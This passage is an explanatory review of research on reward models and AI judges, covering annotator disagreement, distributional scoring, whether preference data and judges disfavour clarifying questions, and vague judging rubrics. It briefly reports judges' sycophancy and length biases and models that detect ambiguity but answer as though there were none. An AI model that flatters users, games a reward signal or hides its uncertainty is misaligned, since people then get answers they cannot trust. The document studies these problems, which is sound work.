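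*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay to get one reply instead of another. A school annotator would pay 0.2 to get the guess instead of the question, and a video annotator would pay 0.8 for the reverse. With 60% school annotators and 40% video annotators, the question is ahead by an average of 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20, which equals the difference in value. The paper proves that such data can identify the best behaviour where comparisons can't.

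Both methods need annotators who can give replies sensible numerical ratings. An annotator who assumes school work and finds the clarifying question irritating may rate it 0.3, even if a real parent would happily answer it. Averages also reflect the annotators' readings rather than the users'. If 90% of annotators assume school work but only 60% of parents mean it, the school guess gets an average rating of 0.9 and beats the question after all.

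The available tests can't show whether ratings help with underspecified requests. Zhang and colleagues trained least-squares models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five annotators rate each reply from 1 to 5. These models agreed with annotators' preferences about 67% of the time, compared with 68% for Bradley-Terry models. But a model can lose accuracy on this measure by preferring the better reply. Suppose a clarifying question is the better reply, but 60% of annotators prefer a guess. A model that ranks the question higher would agree with only 40% of them.

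### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score also hides disagreement. Two replies' scores might differ by only 0.27 because nearly everyone finds the replies about equally good, or because annotators are sharply divided.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the single score but makes the gap between replies depend on how much disagreement is expected. A language model judges each pair ten times, and the verdicts give a margin m, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly. Training then minimises −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), which pushes scores further apart on pairs where the verdicts agree. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. In the laptop example, this method would make the reward model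 less confident about the guess but wouldn't rank the question above it. If all ten verdicts were based on the assumption of school work, the margin would be 1 and training would push the guess further ahead.

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. The categorical model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The mean-variance model gives each reply a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts that

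P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread stands for variation due to hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

They tested both on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labels favour the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They mixed the labels so that the standard behind each one couldn't be inferred from the prompt. With the mean-variance model, hidden context accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 11% on the helpfulness labels and 23% on the harmlessness labels.

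They then scored each reply by the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile, instead of its average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The cautious categorical model did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, two points lower than the standard model's.

The same caution would favour the laptop question, because the guess, unlike the question, is sometimes worth nothing. But it would be excessive. If 95% of parents meant school work, the guess would be worth 0.95 on average, but its 1st percentile would still be 0, so the model would prefer to ask.

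The early mean-variance model did poorly on ordinary preference data, and Zhang and colleagues improved it. In their version, the difference between two scores follows a bell curve:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μA − μB, σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The correlation ρ is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie, because people tend to judge similar replies alike. The model treats a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's, both spreads are 1 and ρ is zero. The model then expects 24% of annotators to prefer A significantly and 8% to prefer B significantly. Training adjusts the means and spreads until these predictions match the full set of labels, without reducing them to a majority vote.

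Zhang and colleagues tested how well each model picked the reply annotators preferred, and how well it identified pairs of replies on which annotators strongly disagreed. The disagreement score is the probability that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. The MultiPref dataset has four annotators per pair.

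| Model | Accuracy on MultiPref | Disagreement score on MultiPref | Disagreement score on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-variance model | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.582 |

The new model detects disagreement without losing accuracy, though its score of 0.615 is modest. A model that predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 scored higher on HelpSteer2 (0.648), but it needs ratings to train on. Bradley-Terry did slightly worse than chance on both datasets, even when Zhang and colleagues trained it on every annotator's label.

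### Can comparisons reveal the spread?

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that comparisons can't determine how large the means and spreads should be, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

In the laptop example, a cautious score also depends on which reply has the widest spread, which can't be determined from the labels. The favoured reply wins 60% of the time in each of the three pairs. With suitable means, a mean-variance model fits these figures almost exactly if the school guess has a spread of 100 and the other replies have spreads of 1. It fits just as well if the video guess has the spread of 100 instead. A cautious score that subtracts the spread from the mean would put the question first in the first case and the school guess first in the second.

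Fang and colleagues add two labels for each individual reply, showing whether it clears a low bar τ1 and a high bar τ2. If q1 and q2 are the shares of judgements that put it above each bar, and z1 and z2 are the matching points on the normal curve, then

σ = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and μ = τ1 + σz1

For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, and a reply clears the first 80% of the time and the second 40% of the time, its mean is about 0.77 and its spread is about 0.91.

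In practice, the bar labels came from another reward model or an AI judge. A small model trained this way on MultiPref reached up to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry. But on a second benchmark, the version that reached 82% was less accurate than Bradley-Terry, at 56% compared with 59%.

The formula fails for the laptop guess. The 60% of annotators who assume school work put the guess above both bars, and the 40% who assume video editing put it below both, so z1 equals z2 and the formula divides by zero. The formula assumes that the guess's value follows a bell curve with a single peak, but its distribution has two peaks, at 0 and 1.

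*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the distribution of predicted scores for a reply have several peaks. The model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a score, much as image generators refine noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times for one reply gives 32 scores, which can fall into separate groups. In HelpSteer2, 28% of replies had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters.

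The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across several standard tests, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model with the same training data and underlying language model. Its range of scores also matched people's ratings more closely than a single prediction did. It predicted more than one peak for 63% of replies that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings. But it also did so for 38% of replies whose ratings were at most one point apart, so its second peak is often an error.

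Wang and colleagues also used the spread to decide which verdicts not to trust. When they set aside the 30% of helpfulness pairs the model was least certain about, its accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. A developer could send the uncertain pairs to people who know what the user wanted. Penalising spread when choosing a reply gained less than half a point.

### One spread, several causes

Even a perfect prediction of the spread of ratings wouldn't explain why annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of them rate a reply highly and 40% rate it poorly. The same split could arise because they read the request differently, or because they agree about what the user asked for but differ over whether long answers are irritating.

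Whether the assistant should ask a question depends on what the annotators disagree about. A question could prevent a useless recommendation if they disagree about whether the laptop is for school or video, but it would take more time than it saved if they disagree about the length of the product description.

Annotators disagree more often because of taste than because a request is underspecified. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements by hand and allowed each to have several causes. Underspecified requests contributed to 20% of the disagreements from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2, while differences over length contributed to 38% and 44%. An assistant that asked a clarifying question whenever it detected disagreement would therefore ask about many requests whose meaning was clear.

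Annotators also disagree because some make errors, and methods for removing those errors can also remove a less common reading of the request. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to unreliable ones. On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646, and the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. If such a method measures reliability by agreement with others, it will rate an annotator who often thinks of the less common reading as unreliable.

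*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate errors from legitimate disagreement, which it defines as annotators agreeing on which reply is better but not on how good each one is. For example, one annotator might rate the two replies "good" and "normal", while another rates them "good" and "bad". The school and video annotators disagree about which laptop recommendation is better, so their disagreement doesn't meet that definition, even though neither group has made a mistake.

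Contradictory labels can also teach a reward model something irrelevant. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up accidental patterns such as text formatting. If school annotators' favourite replies happened to contain more bullet points, a model might learn to reward bullet points.

The developer could separate these causes by recording why each annotator chose a reply. If an annotator wrote "I assumed it was for homework", the developer would know how that annotator read the request and could tell a disagreement about what the request meant from a disagreement about style.

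## Do annotators and AI judges prefer guesses to questions?

The laptop calculations show that honest labels can rank a guess above a better question. Whether real labels do so is an empirical question. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that preference labels disfavour questions, that reward models and AI judges score questions lower than they deserve, and that assistants ask fewer questions as a result.

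Any of these could be true without the others. Annotators might dislike questions but see so few that a reward model learns almost nothing about them. An assistant might seldom ask questions because it seldom asked them before preference training. The evidence is best for AI judges, but those studies are small or crude. There is hardly any direct evidence about human annotators. Preference training did make some kinds of question rarer in small models from 2023, but the leading assistants of 2025 asked much more often than most of their predecessors.

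### What the labels favour

The most direct evidence about labels comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, for which Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) searched for questions in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones, a difference far too large to be chance in a dataset of this size. The labels came from GPT-4, which rated four replies to each of about 64,000 prompts for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*). The count shows what one AI judge favoured in 2023, not what human annotators prefer.

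It also covers every kind of question, including "Would you like more detail?" at the end of a full answer, and doesn't separate necessary questions from ones that wasted the user's time. If questions turned up independently in the two replies of a pair, these percentages would mean that a reply with a question beat one without about 42% of the time. A sensible judge could produce that figure. Suppose one request in five needed a question. If replies with questions won 90% of the time on those requests and 30% of the time on the rest, they would win 42% overall.

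A tally of how often questions win or lose in human preference data would also mix very different cases. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 169,000 preference pairs, comes from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Hauptvogel and colleagues print two of its pairs that involve questions. In one, a worker typed "Find the year Nebraska joined the union" and preferred "1867" to "What year?" Nothing was missing from the request, so the worker was right to reject the question. In the other, a worker asked for the best book series of all time and both replies asked about the worker's interests, so a question would win whichever reply the worker picked. The researchers chose these pairs because their automatic labelling got them wrong, so the pairs may not be typical.

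Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. They left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators then disagreed about the better reply on 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. The team identified ten causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset. Three team members then labelled 50 new disagreements from each to see how well they agreed with one another. The causes fall into four groups: underspecified requests, differences of style, refusals and errors.

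Underspecified requests were a cause of 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, which made them about as common a cause as formatting in MultiPref (20%) and errors in HelpSteer2 (24%). Multiplying these figures by the share of pairs in each dataset on which annotators disagreed suggests that underspecified requests visibly divided annotators on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These estimates are rough because the small samples leave a margin of roughly ten percentage points around the 20% and 22%, and because the three researchers agreed only moderately about causes, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

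This evidence doesn't show that annotators prefer guesses to questions. Zhang and colleagues attributed a disagreement to an underspecified request when the two replies addressed different valid readings of it, as two guesses would. Their example is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply describes itself as a server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. The sample also excludes pairs on which annotators agreed, so it would leave out a case where they all assumed the laptop was for school work and rejected a reply that asked about it.

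### How reward models and AI judges score questions

Single-score reward models are poor at detecting disagreement among annotators. They can score two replies almost as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one by least squares on HelpSteer2's combined five-point ratings. On average, its scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply split, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

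An AI judge was just as decisive. It used the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, an automatic test of chatbots, and named a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 76% of those on which they were sharply split. On HelpSteer2, the figure was 65% in both cases. So a judge can pick a winner even when annotators are sharply split, but these figures don't show whether it prefers guesses or questions.

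Zhang and colleagues next tested which kind of response an AI judge scores higher. They took underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, and had GPT-4o separate Overton responses from clarifying questions. The judge scored each reply individually, giving Overton responses an average of 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions 6.94.

A gap of 1.5 points is large enough to shape an assistant's habits, but it isn't clearly a mistake. In the laptop example, a small change in how much the user's time is worth can determine whether the question or the Overton response is better. The averages may also cover different prompts, since a model is more likely to ask when a request is hopelessly unclear, and any reply to such a request might score badly. More importantly, the comparison leaves out guesses, so a judge who prefers Overton responses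 to questions could still prefer questions to guesses.

The evidence comparing clarifying questions with direct answers comes from WildBench, in which an AI judge assesses chatbots' replies to real users' prompts. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional reward models to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. Eight of these were underspecified, and in six of the eight, one chatbot asked for clarification instead of answering. The judge ruled against the clarifying reply in five of those six cases.

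Questions losing on five of six prompts is little more than a reason to run a larger test. A judge choosing at random would produce at least five losses about 11% of the time, and the result is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The prompts were also unusual, because they were picked for being divisive, and the study doesn't establish that asking was the best reply to any of them.

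The judge's treatment of refusals may help explain why questions might do badly. Among pairs of replies to potentially harmful prompts that had divided annotators, replies that gave the user exactly what they asked for won 68% of the time against refusals and lost 18%. When both replies were refusals, those that proposed a solution won 74% of the time, while those that plainly said they couldn't help won 22%. The judge seems to reward replies that contain something the user can use, which a bare question doesn't yet provide. If that is the reason, an answer with a stated assumption should score better than a bare question, but Zhang and colleagues didn't score that kind of reply separately.

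Newer tests of judges mostly don't measure whether they prefer guesses to questions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve biases, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy, but not this one. It found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model were highly susceptible to several of the twelve. A clarifying question tends to be shorter and less assertive than a guess, so a judge biased towards long or confident replies would mark it down even if it had no bias against questions themselves.

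*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also has no category for clarifying questions. Wang and colleagues list its six categories as factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Most of its 1,865 examples require the reward model to pick the one good reply out of four. A reward model could do well in every category while scoring all clarifying questions too low, and a developer who chose it based on those results would not know.

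### Whether preference training makes assistants ask less

*Grounding Gaps* comes closest to a direct experiment, although the models it tested are now outdated. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. They showed a model part of each conversation and had it write the next message as the supporter, teacher or persuader. They then used GPT-4 to check the human and machine messages for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

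GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these. That figure is weaker evidence about clarification than it seems, because it includes acknowledgements, which aren't questions and were 83% rarer in the model's messages. People rarely asked for clarification either. They did so in 0.3% of messages when persuading, 3.1% when giving emotional support and 3.8% when teaching.

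To test whether training was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preference data, including HH-RLHF. The table gives results for the emotional-support conversations. Agreement is Cohen's kappa times 100, so 0 means the model and the human supporter clarified at the same moments no more often than chance, and 100 means they always did.

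| Writer | Messages that clarify | Messages that follow up | Agreement on when to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before preference training | 0.47% | 20.0% | 12 |
| Mistral after DPO | 0.93% | 16.0% | 10 |
| Llama before preference training | 2.24% | 15.2% | 14 |
| Llama after DPO | 2.11% | 11.2% | 5 |
| Llama after reinforcement learning | 2.58% | 12.1% | 7 |
| People | 3.05% | 27.9% | 48 |

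The researchers' main result for clarification is a correlation of −0.78 between the amount of DPO training Mistral had received and its agreement with people. A correlation of that size means agreement fell fairly steadily over the ten saved versions of the model, but not necessarily by much. The table shows a drop of less than three points, with margins of error of 16 points before training and 13 after. The human benchmark is also weak, because it comes from a side experiment in which therapists and counsellors wrote only four clarifications between them.

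These results don't support the claim that preference training makes models clarify less often. At most, it makes them clarify at the wrong moments. Mistral's clarification rate roughly doubled, but in 100 conversations with 11 supporter messages each, both the old and new rates amount to about ten messages at most. Llama's rate fell slightly with DPO and rose with reinforcement learning. Its largest change came before preference training, when training on example conversations lowered it from 3.01%, almost the human rate, to 2.24%.

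The column for follow-up questions shows a different result, which may be more relevant. Preference training made follow-ups between a fifth and a quarter rarer in both models. Shaikh and colleagues define a clarification as an attempt to clear up something already said, and a follow-up as a request for further information. They suggest that a question is probably a follow-up if it sounds natural after "OK". "OK, what will she use it for?" sounds natural, so the most useful question about the laptop is a follow-up.

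The Mistral results therefore support two of the three claims. The labels in UltraFeedback disfavoured replies with questions, and a model trained on those labels asked fewer questions. This is the best evidence that preference labels can discourage asking. But it comes from one small model, with overlapping margins of error, and only from emotional support conversations, where many follow-up questions are meant to keep a person talking rather than to clarify a request. No one repeated the training with only the labels on questions changed, which would show whether those labels were the cause.

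Logs of real use are broader evidence, but they can't isolate the effect of training. For *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label conversations between users and OpenAI models on two chat services. The models clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. The paper presents this as a threefold gap between people and models, but users and assistants have different roles. In MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns.

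Other differences were harder to dismiss. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In the logs, users asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but in MultiWOZ, users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. However, when the researchers labelled messages by hand, much of their early disagreement was over which questions were follow-ups and which were clarifying questions. They also caution that the datasets contain different tasks.

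The team then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening prompts. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were marked correct on 96% of the prompts labeled as needing no question, but on only 2% of those labeled as needing one. The labels come from a model that predicts, from the prompt alone, whether the user will later have to clarify, correct or follow up. That model scored 0.61 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, though the team kept only its most confident correct predictions. One prompt labeled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", to which a list of common causes seems a decent reply. The tested models hardly ever asked a question, but they may sometimes have been right not to.

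Later models are evidence against the idea that training on preferences inevitably suppresses questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of whether assistants ask clarifying questions. The average score was 24%, and twelve older models scored below 10%. But several recent models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, scored 67%, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the query, such as a word limit.

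*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), by contrast, found that models often detect that a query is ambiguous but by default answer as if it weren't. It blames a mismatch between reward signals and the models' knowledge. The finding rules out the simple explanation that models fail to notice the ambiguity, but the paper infers the role of rewards from the models' behaviour.

### Other reasons why questions might lose

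A shortage of questions in the data could produce the same behaviour even if the labels were unbiased. If an assistant asks for clarification in 2% of its replies and a developer samples two replies to each prompt, only about 390 pairs in 10,000 would contain one question and one answer, and those pairs would be spread across every subject users bring up. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it can strengthen only replies that the assistant sometimes produces, so even a reward model that scored questions perfectly would have little effect on an assistant that never asked one.

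The choice of prompts may partly explain the shortage. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers skipped requests whose task was very unclear, where asking a question is most justified. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, also suspect that clear requests are over-represented in preference training. But when they had a language model sort 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a dataset that developers use for preference training, it marked more than 23% as lacking something important, such as "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car."

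Annotators may also reject questions because the questions are bad. In *Grounding Gaps*, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the emotional-support conversations until it was instructed to do so where necessary. It then asked in 1.2% of messages, but its timing matched the human supporters' slightly less often than chance. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions made users more satisfied, but they had filtered the questions first. GPT-5 wrote 54 candidates, and two researchers rated them and kept the best 18. An annotator who sees unfiltered questions may be right to prefer a guess.

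Length may also affect which reply is preferred. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the longer reply in a pair was preferred 57% of the time in UltraFeedback and 70% in MT-Bench, a small dataset that graduate students labelled, but only 52% in HH-RLHF. Clarifying questions are short, and in Herlihy and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 they were the shortest kind of reply on average. In a dataset like MT-Bench, a question could therefore lose to a guess just because it is shorter. A fair test would compare questions with guesses of about the same length.

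Models may also tend to answer before any of this training. *Navigating Rifts* cites research showing that they already lean towards following instructions before anyone trains them to, probably because the text they learn from contains so many instructions followed by answers. That fits the 2% rate in the chat logs, but it fits the Llama results less well, since that model clarified almost as often as people did until its later training began.

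The explanation closest to the argument about hidden readings is a conjecture by Herlihy and colleagues that annotators may not want what users want and usually judge one reply at a time. They illustrate the second problem with a simulation in which GPT-4 recommends films to a user with up to four requirements. A clarifying question scores nothing on the first turn because it recommends no films. When the request has revealed at most one requirement, asking leads to clearly better recommendations on the second turn, but an annotator who sees only the first turn does not see that improvement. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) avoids this problem by basing the preference on the final answer.

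The simulation shows how such a bias could arise, but it involved no annotators. HH-RLHF could help test for this bias in annotators, because its crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages and could answer a question on the next turn. If annotators disfavor questions because the requests aren't their own, good clarifying questions should win more often in HH-RLHF than in datasets where annotators judge other people's requests. The comparison would have to be limited to requests that leave something out. Otherwise, the rejection of an unnecessary question such as "What year?" could be mistaken for a bias against questions.

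## What if the judging instructions are vague too?

A judge who has decided what a parent means by "cheap" still has to decide what the developer means by "helpful", "appropriate" or "in sufficient detail". These terms have borderline cases too, so one judge can pass a reply that another fails.

Suppose again that reasonable thresholds for "cheap" run evenly from $400 to $600, and that the judging instruction is "Pass a reply if the price is appropriate to the request." A lenient judge passes a price if it is cheap on at least one reasonable threshold, a moderate judge if it is cheap on most of them, and a strict judge only if it is cheap on all of them.

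| Price | Thresholds on which it is cheap | Lenient judge | Moderate judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $390 | 100% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $480 | 60% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $520 | 40% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| $610 | 0% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of these judges has misread the instruction. But a developer who sees that the $520 laptop failed can't tell whether the judge thought parents wanted to spend less or the judge just wanted to be surer that parents would accept the price.

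A second vague criterion makes the result harder to predict. Suppose each judge picks one threshold for "cheap", 40% of judges accept $520, and 60% think the reply gives enough detail. If the two opinions are unrelated, 24% of judges pass the reply on both criteria. If everyone who accepts the price also accepts the level of detail, 40% do. If everyone who accepts the price wants more detail, no judge passes the reply on both.

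Vague instructions can also do more damage than a vague request, because they affect every label in the dataset. If most annotators interpret "appropriate" too strictly, they will make similar errors, and collecting more labels won't cancel those errors out.

### What developers ask judges to do

OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to skip very unclear requests, so each annotator's idea of "very unclear" determined whether they skipped a request or filled in the gaps. Similarly, HelpSteer2's five-point ratings and MultiPref's slight and significant preferences depend on how each person distinguishes neighbouring grades.

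Companies also publish documents about how their assistants should behave, and anyone who scores replies against these has the same difficulty. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of the behaviour it wants, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

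Several of these values apply to the laptop request, and they favour different replies. Faithfulness to intent includes a new subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what someone wants, which favours an inference if the parent has mentioned the daughter's films before. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, which favours stating an assumption. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose, which favours showing both laptops or asking. A judge with only the five values would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

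The document also describes behavior that OpenAI is still aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic has used general principles more directly in its Constitutional AI method, in which a model criticises its own replies against a list of written rules. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out that such rules have to be broad to cover many situations, so they contain terms such as "harmful" and "less risky for humanity in the long run". They cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of AI judges applied Anthropic's rules to the same scenarios and disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of them.

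### When more than one rating is correct

Disagreement of this kind makes it hard to check whether a judge is any good. Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing its ratings with a "gold label", a single answer that combines several people's ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* that this test goes wrong when an item has more than one correct rating.

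Their example asks whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might answer no, because "Cheesehead" is an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team. A Dutch rater might answer yes, because the word was a slur in the Second World War. The valid response set contains every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation, which here means both yes and no. The two ways of measuring a judge's accuracy are then

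accuracy against gold labels = P(judge's rating = gold label)

accuracy against valid sets = P(judge's rating is in the valid set)

In a simulation, a judge's agreement with the gold labels understated its true accuracy, and the gap grew as more items had several correct answers. Suppose an AI judge matches the gold label on 75 of 100 items, and all the gold labels are acceptable answers. If a developer knows that 30 of the items might have two correct answers, but not which ones, all 25 mismatches could be among them, so the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. If the developer knows which 30 items they are and finds only 7 of the mismatches there, the true accuracy must be between 75% and 82%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest finding such items by looking for low agreement among raters.

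However, accepting any valid answer, as the lenient judge in the table above does, is a poor way to train an assistant. An assistant that guesses and recommends the $350 laptop is right on one reasonable reading of the request, so its answer would count as correct every time, including for the parents whose daughter edits video.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) takes the idea further by asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable. It calls these ratings a response set, in contrast to a forced choice of one rating.

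Forced choices can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose people think "sufficient" and "insufficient" are both reasonable ratings for a reply's level of detail, but choose "insufficient" when they have to pick one. Judge A also finds both reasonable but picks "sufficient". Judge B thinks only "insufficient" is reasonable. B agrees with people on every forced choice and A on none, even though A's response set, meaning all the ratings it finds reasonable, is the same as theirs and B's leaves out "sufficient".

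The forced choices alone can't reveal this, because they fit many different sets of opinions. If 40% of raters choose "sufficient", the share who would accept that rating is

0.4 + β × 0.6

where β is the chance that someone who chose "insufficient" would also have accepted "sufficient". The researchers estimated this number for AI judges by giving them both kinds of instruction. On one task, rating how fluent a summary was, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model. Using those two values here, either 46% or 72% of raters would accept "sufficient". A developer who passes replies that at least half of raters accept would fail the reply in the first case and pass it in the second.

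The main experiments covered eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. The researchers picked the best judge by each measure of agreement, then tested how well that judge filtered out bad text and estimated how common such text was. Judges picked by the usual forced-choice measures did as much as 31% worse than those picked by comparing response sets. In the fluency task, one such forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing the former added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. But on another task, choosing by a standard measure gave the right judge.

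Collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items was enough to convert the remaining forced choices and get almost the full benefit. Where possible, though, the researchers would rather fix the instructions, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie".

The datasets held only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated people's response sets, using values of β from the range they had found in the models. The experiments therefore show only how badly a developer could choose if people vary as much as models do in how they resolve ambiguous cases. Response sets also take raters more effort than forced choices.

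Applying the method to preference pairs could recover some of the information missing from the labels. Suppose 60% of annotators assume school work and choose the guess over the clarifying question, but half of them would also accept the question as better. The other 40% accept only the question. Then 70% of annotators accept "the question is better" and 60% accept "the guess is better", even though the guess wins 60% to 40% when annotators must pick one. The experiments didn't cover clarifying questions, so it's unknown whether that many annotators would accept both verdicts.

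### Measuring the vagueness of an instruction

A developer could also look for vague instructions before anyone uses them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score the ambiguity of laws, policies and other texts that tell people what to do. Its method, DELTA, applies the text to concrete cases and measures how much people disagree about the outcome.

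Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? The answers should be opposites, but they often aren't when a policy barely touches on a case. A rule that "students cannot use AI for their homework" neither clearly permits nor clearly prohibits a student from using AI to revise. A rater who answers "permits" and "doesn't prohibit" scores 1, one who answers the reverse scores 0, and one who gives the same answer to both questions scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement on that case is

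d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

and the policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases. If all raters think that "sufficient detail" permits a certain reply, d is 0. If 80% think so and 20% think it prohibits the reply, d is 0.64, and an even split gives the maximum of 1.

A score of 1 can also come from raters who all answer 0.5 because none of them can tell how the rule applies. The formula separates this indecision from disagreement between raters, which is useful to someone revising a rubric. If annotators are individually unsure what "sufficient detail" requires, a definition or an example might help. If half are sure it requires battery life and half are sure it doesn't, the developer has to decide between them or accept both answers.

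Because finding enough raters is slow, the team also built an automatic version. GPT-5 writes difficult cases and invents people with opposing interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers as each of them. To check this version, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech about harm or violence and had people apply them to 20 real campus controversies. Each policy had 30 raters, divided evenly among Republicans, independents and Democrats. The automatic and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the policies.

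That is only moderate agreement, in one subject area, but simpler methods did worse. Asking a language model to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 gave a weak correlation, even when the prompt told it to imagine cases on which people would disagree. In another test, the researchers built 20 policies, half of which would divide the simulated raters. DELTA ranked the ten uncontroversial policies as the least ambiguous, while the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it doesn't show how often such ratings fail in practice. But it suggests that having several judges apply a rubric to borderline replies is more informative than asking an AI judge whether the rubric is clear.

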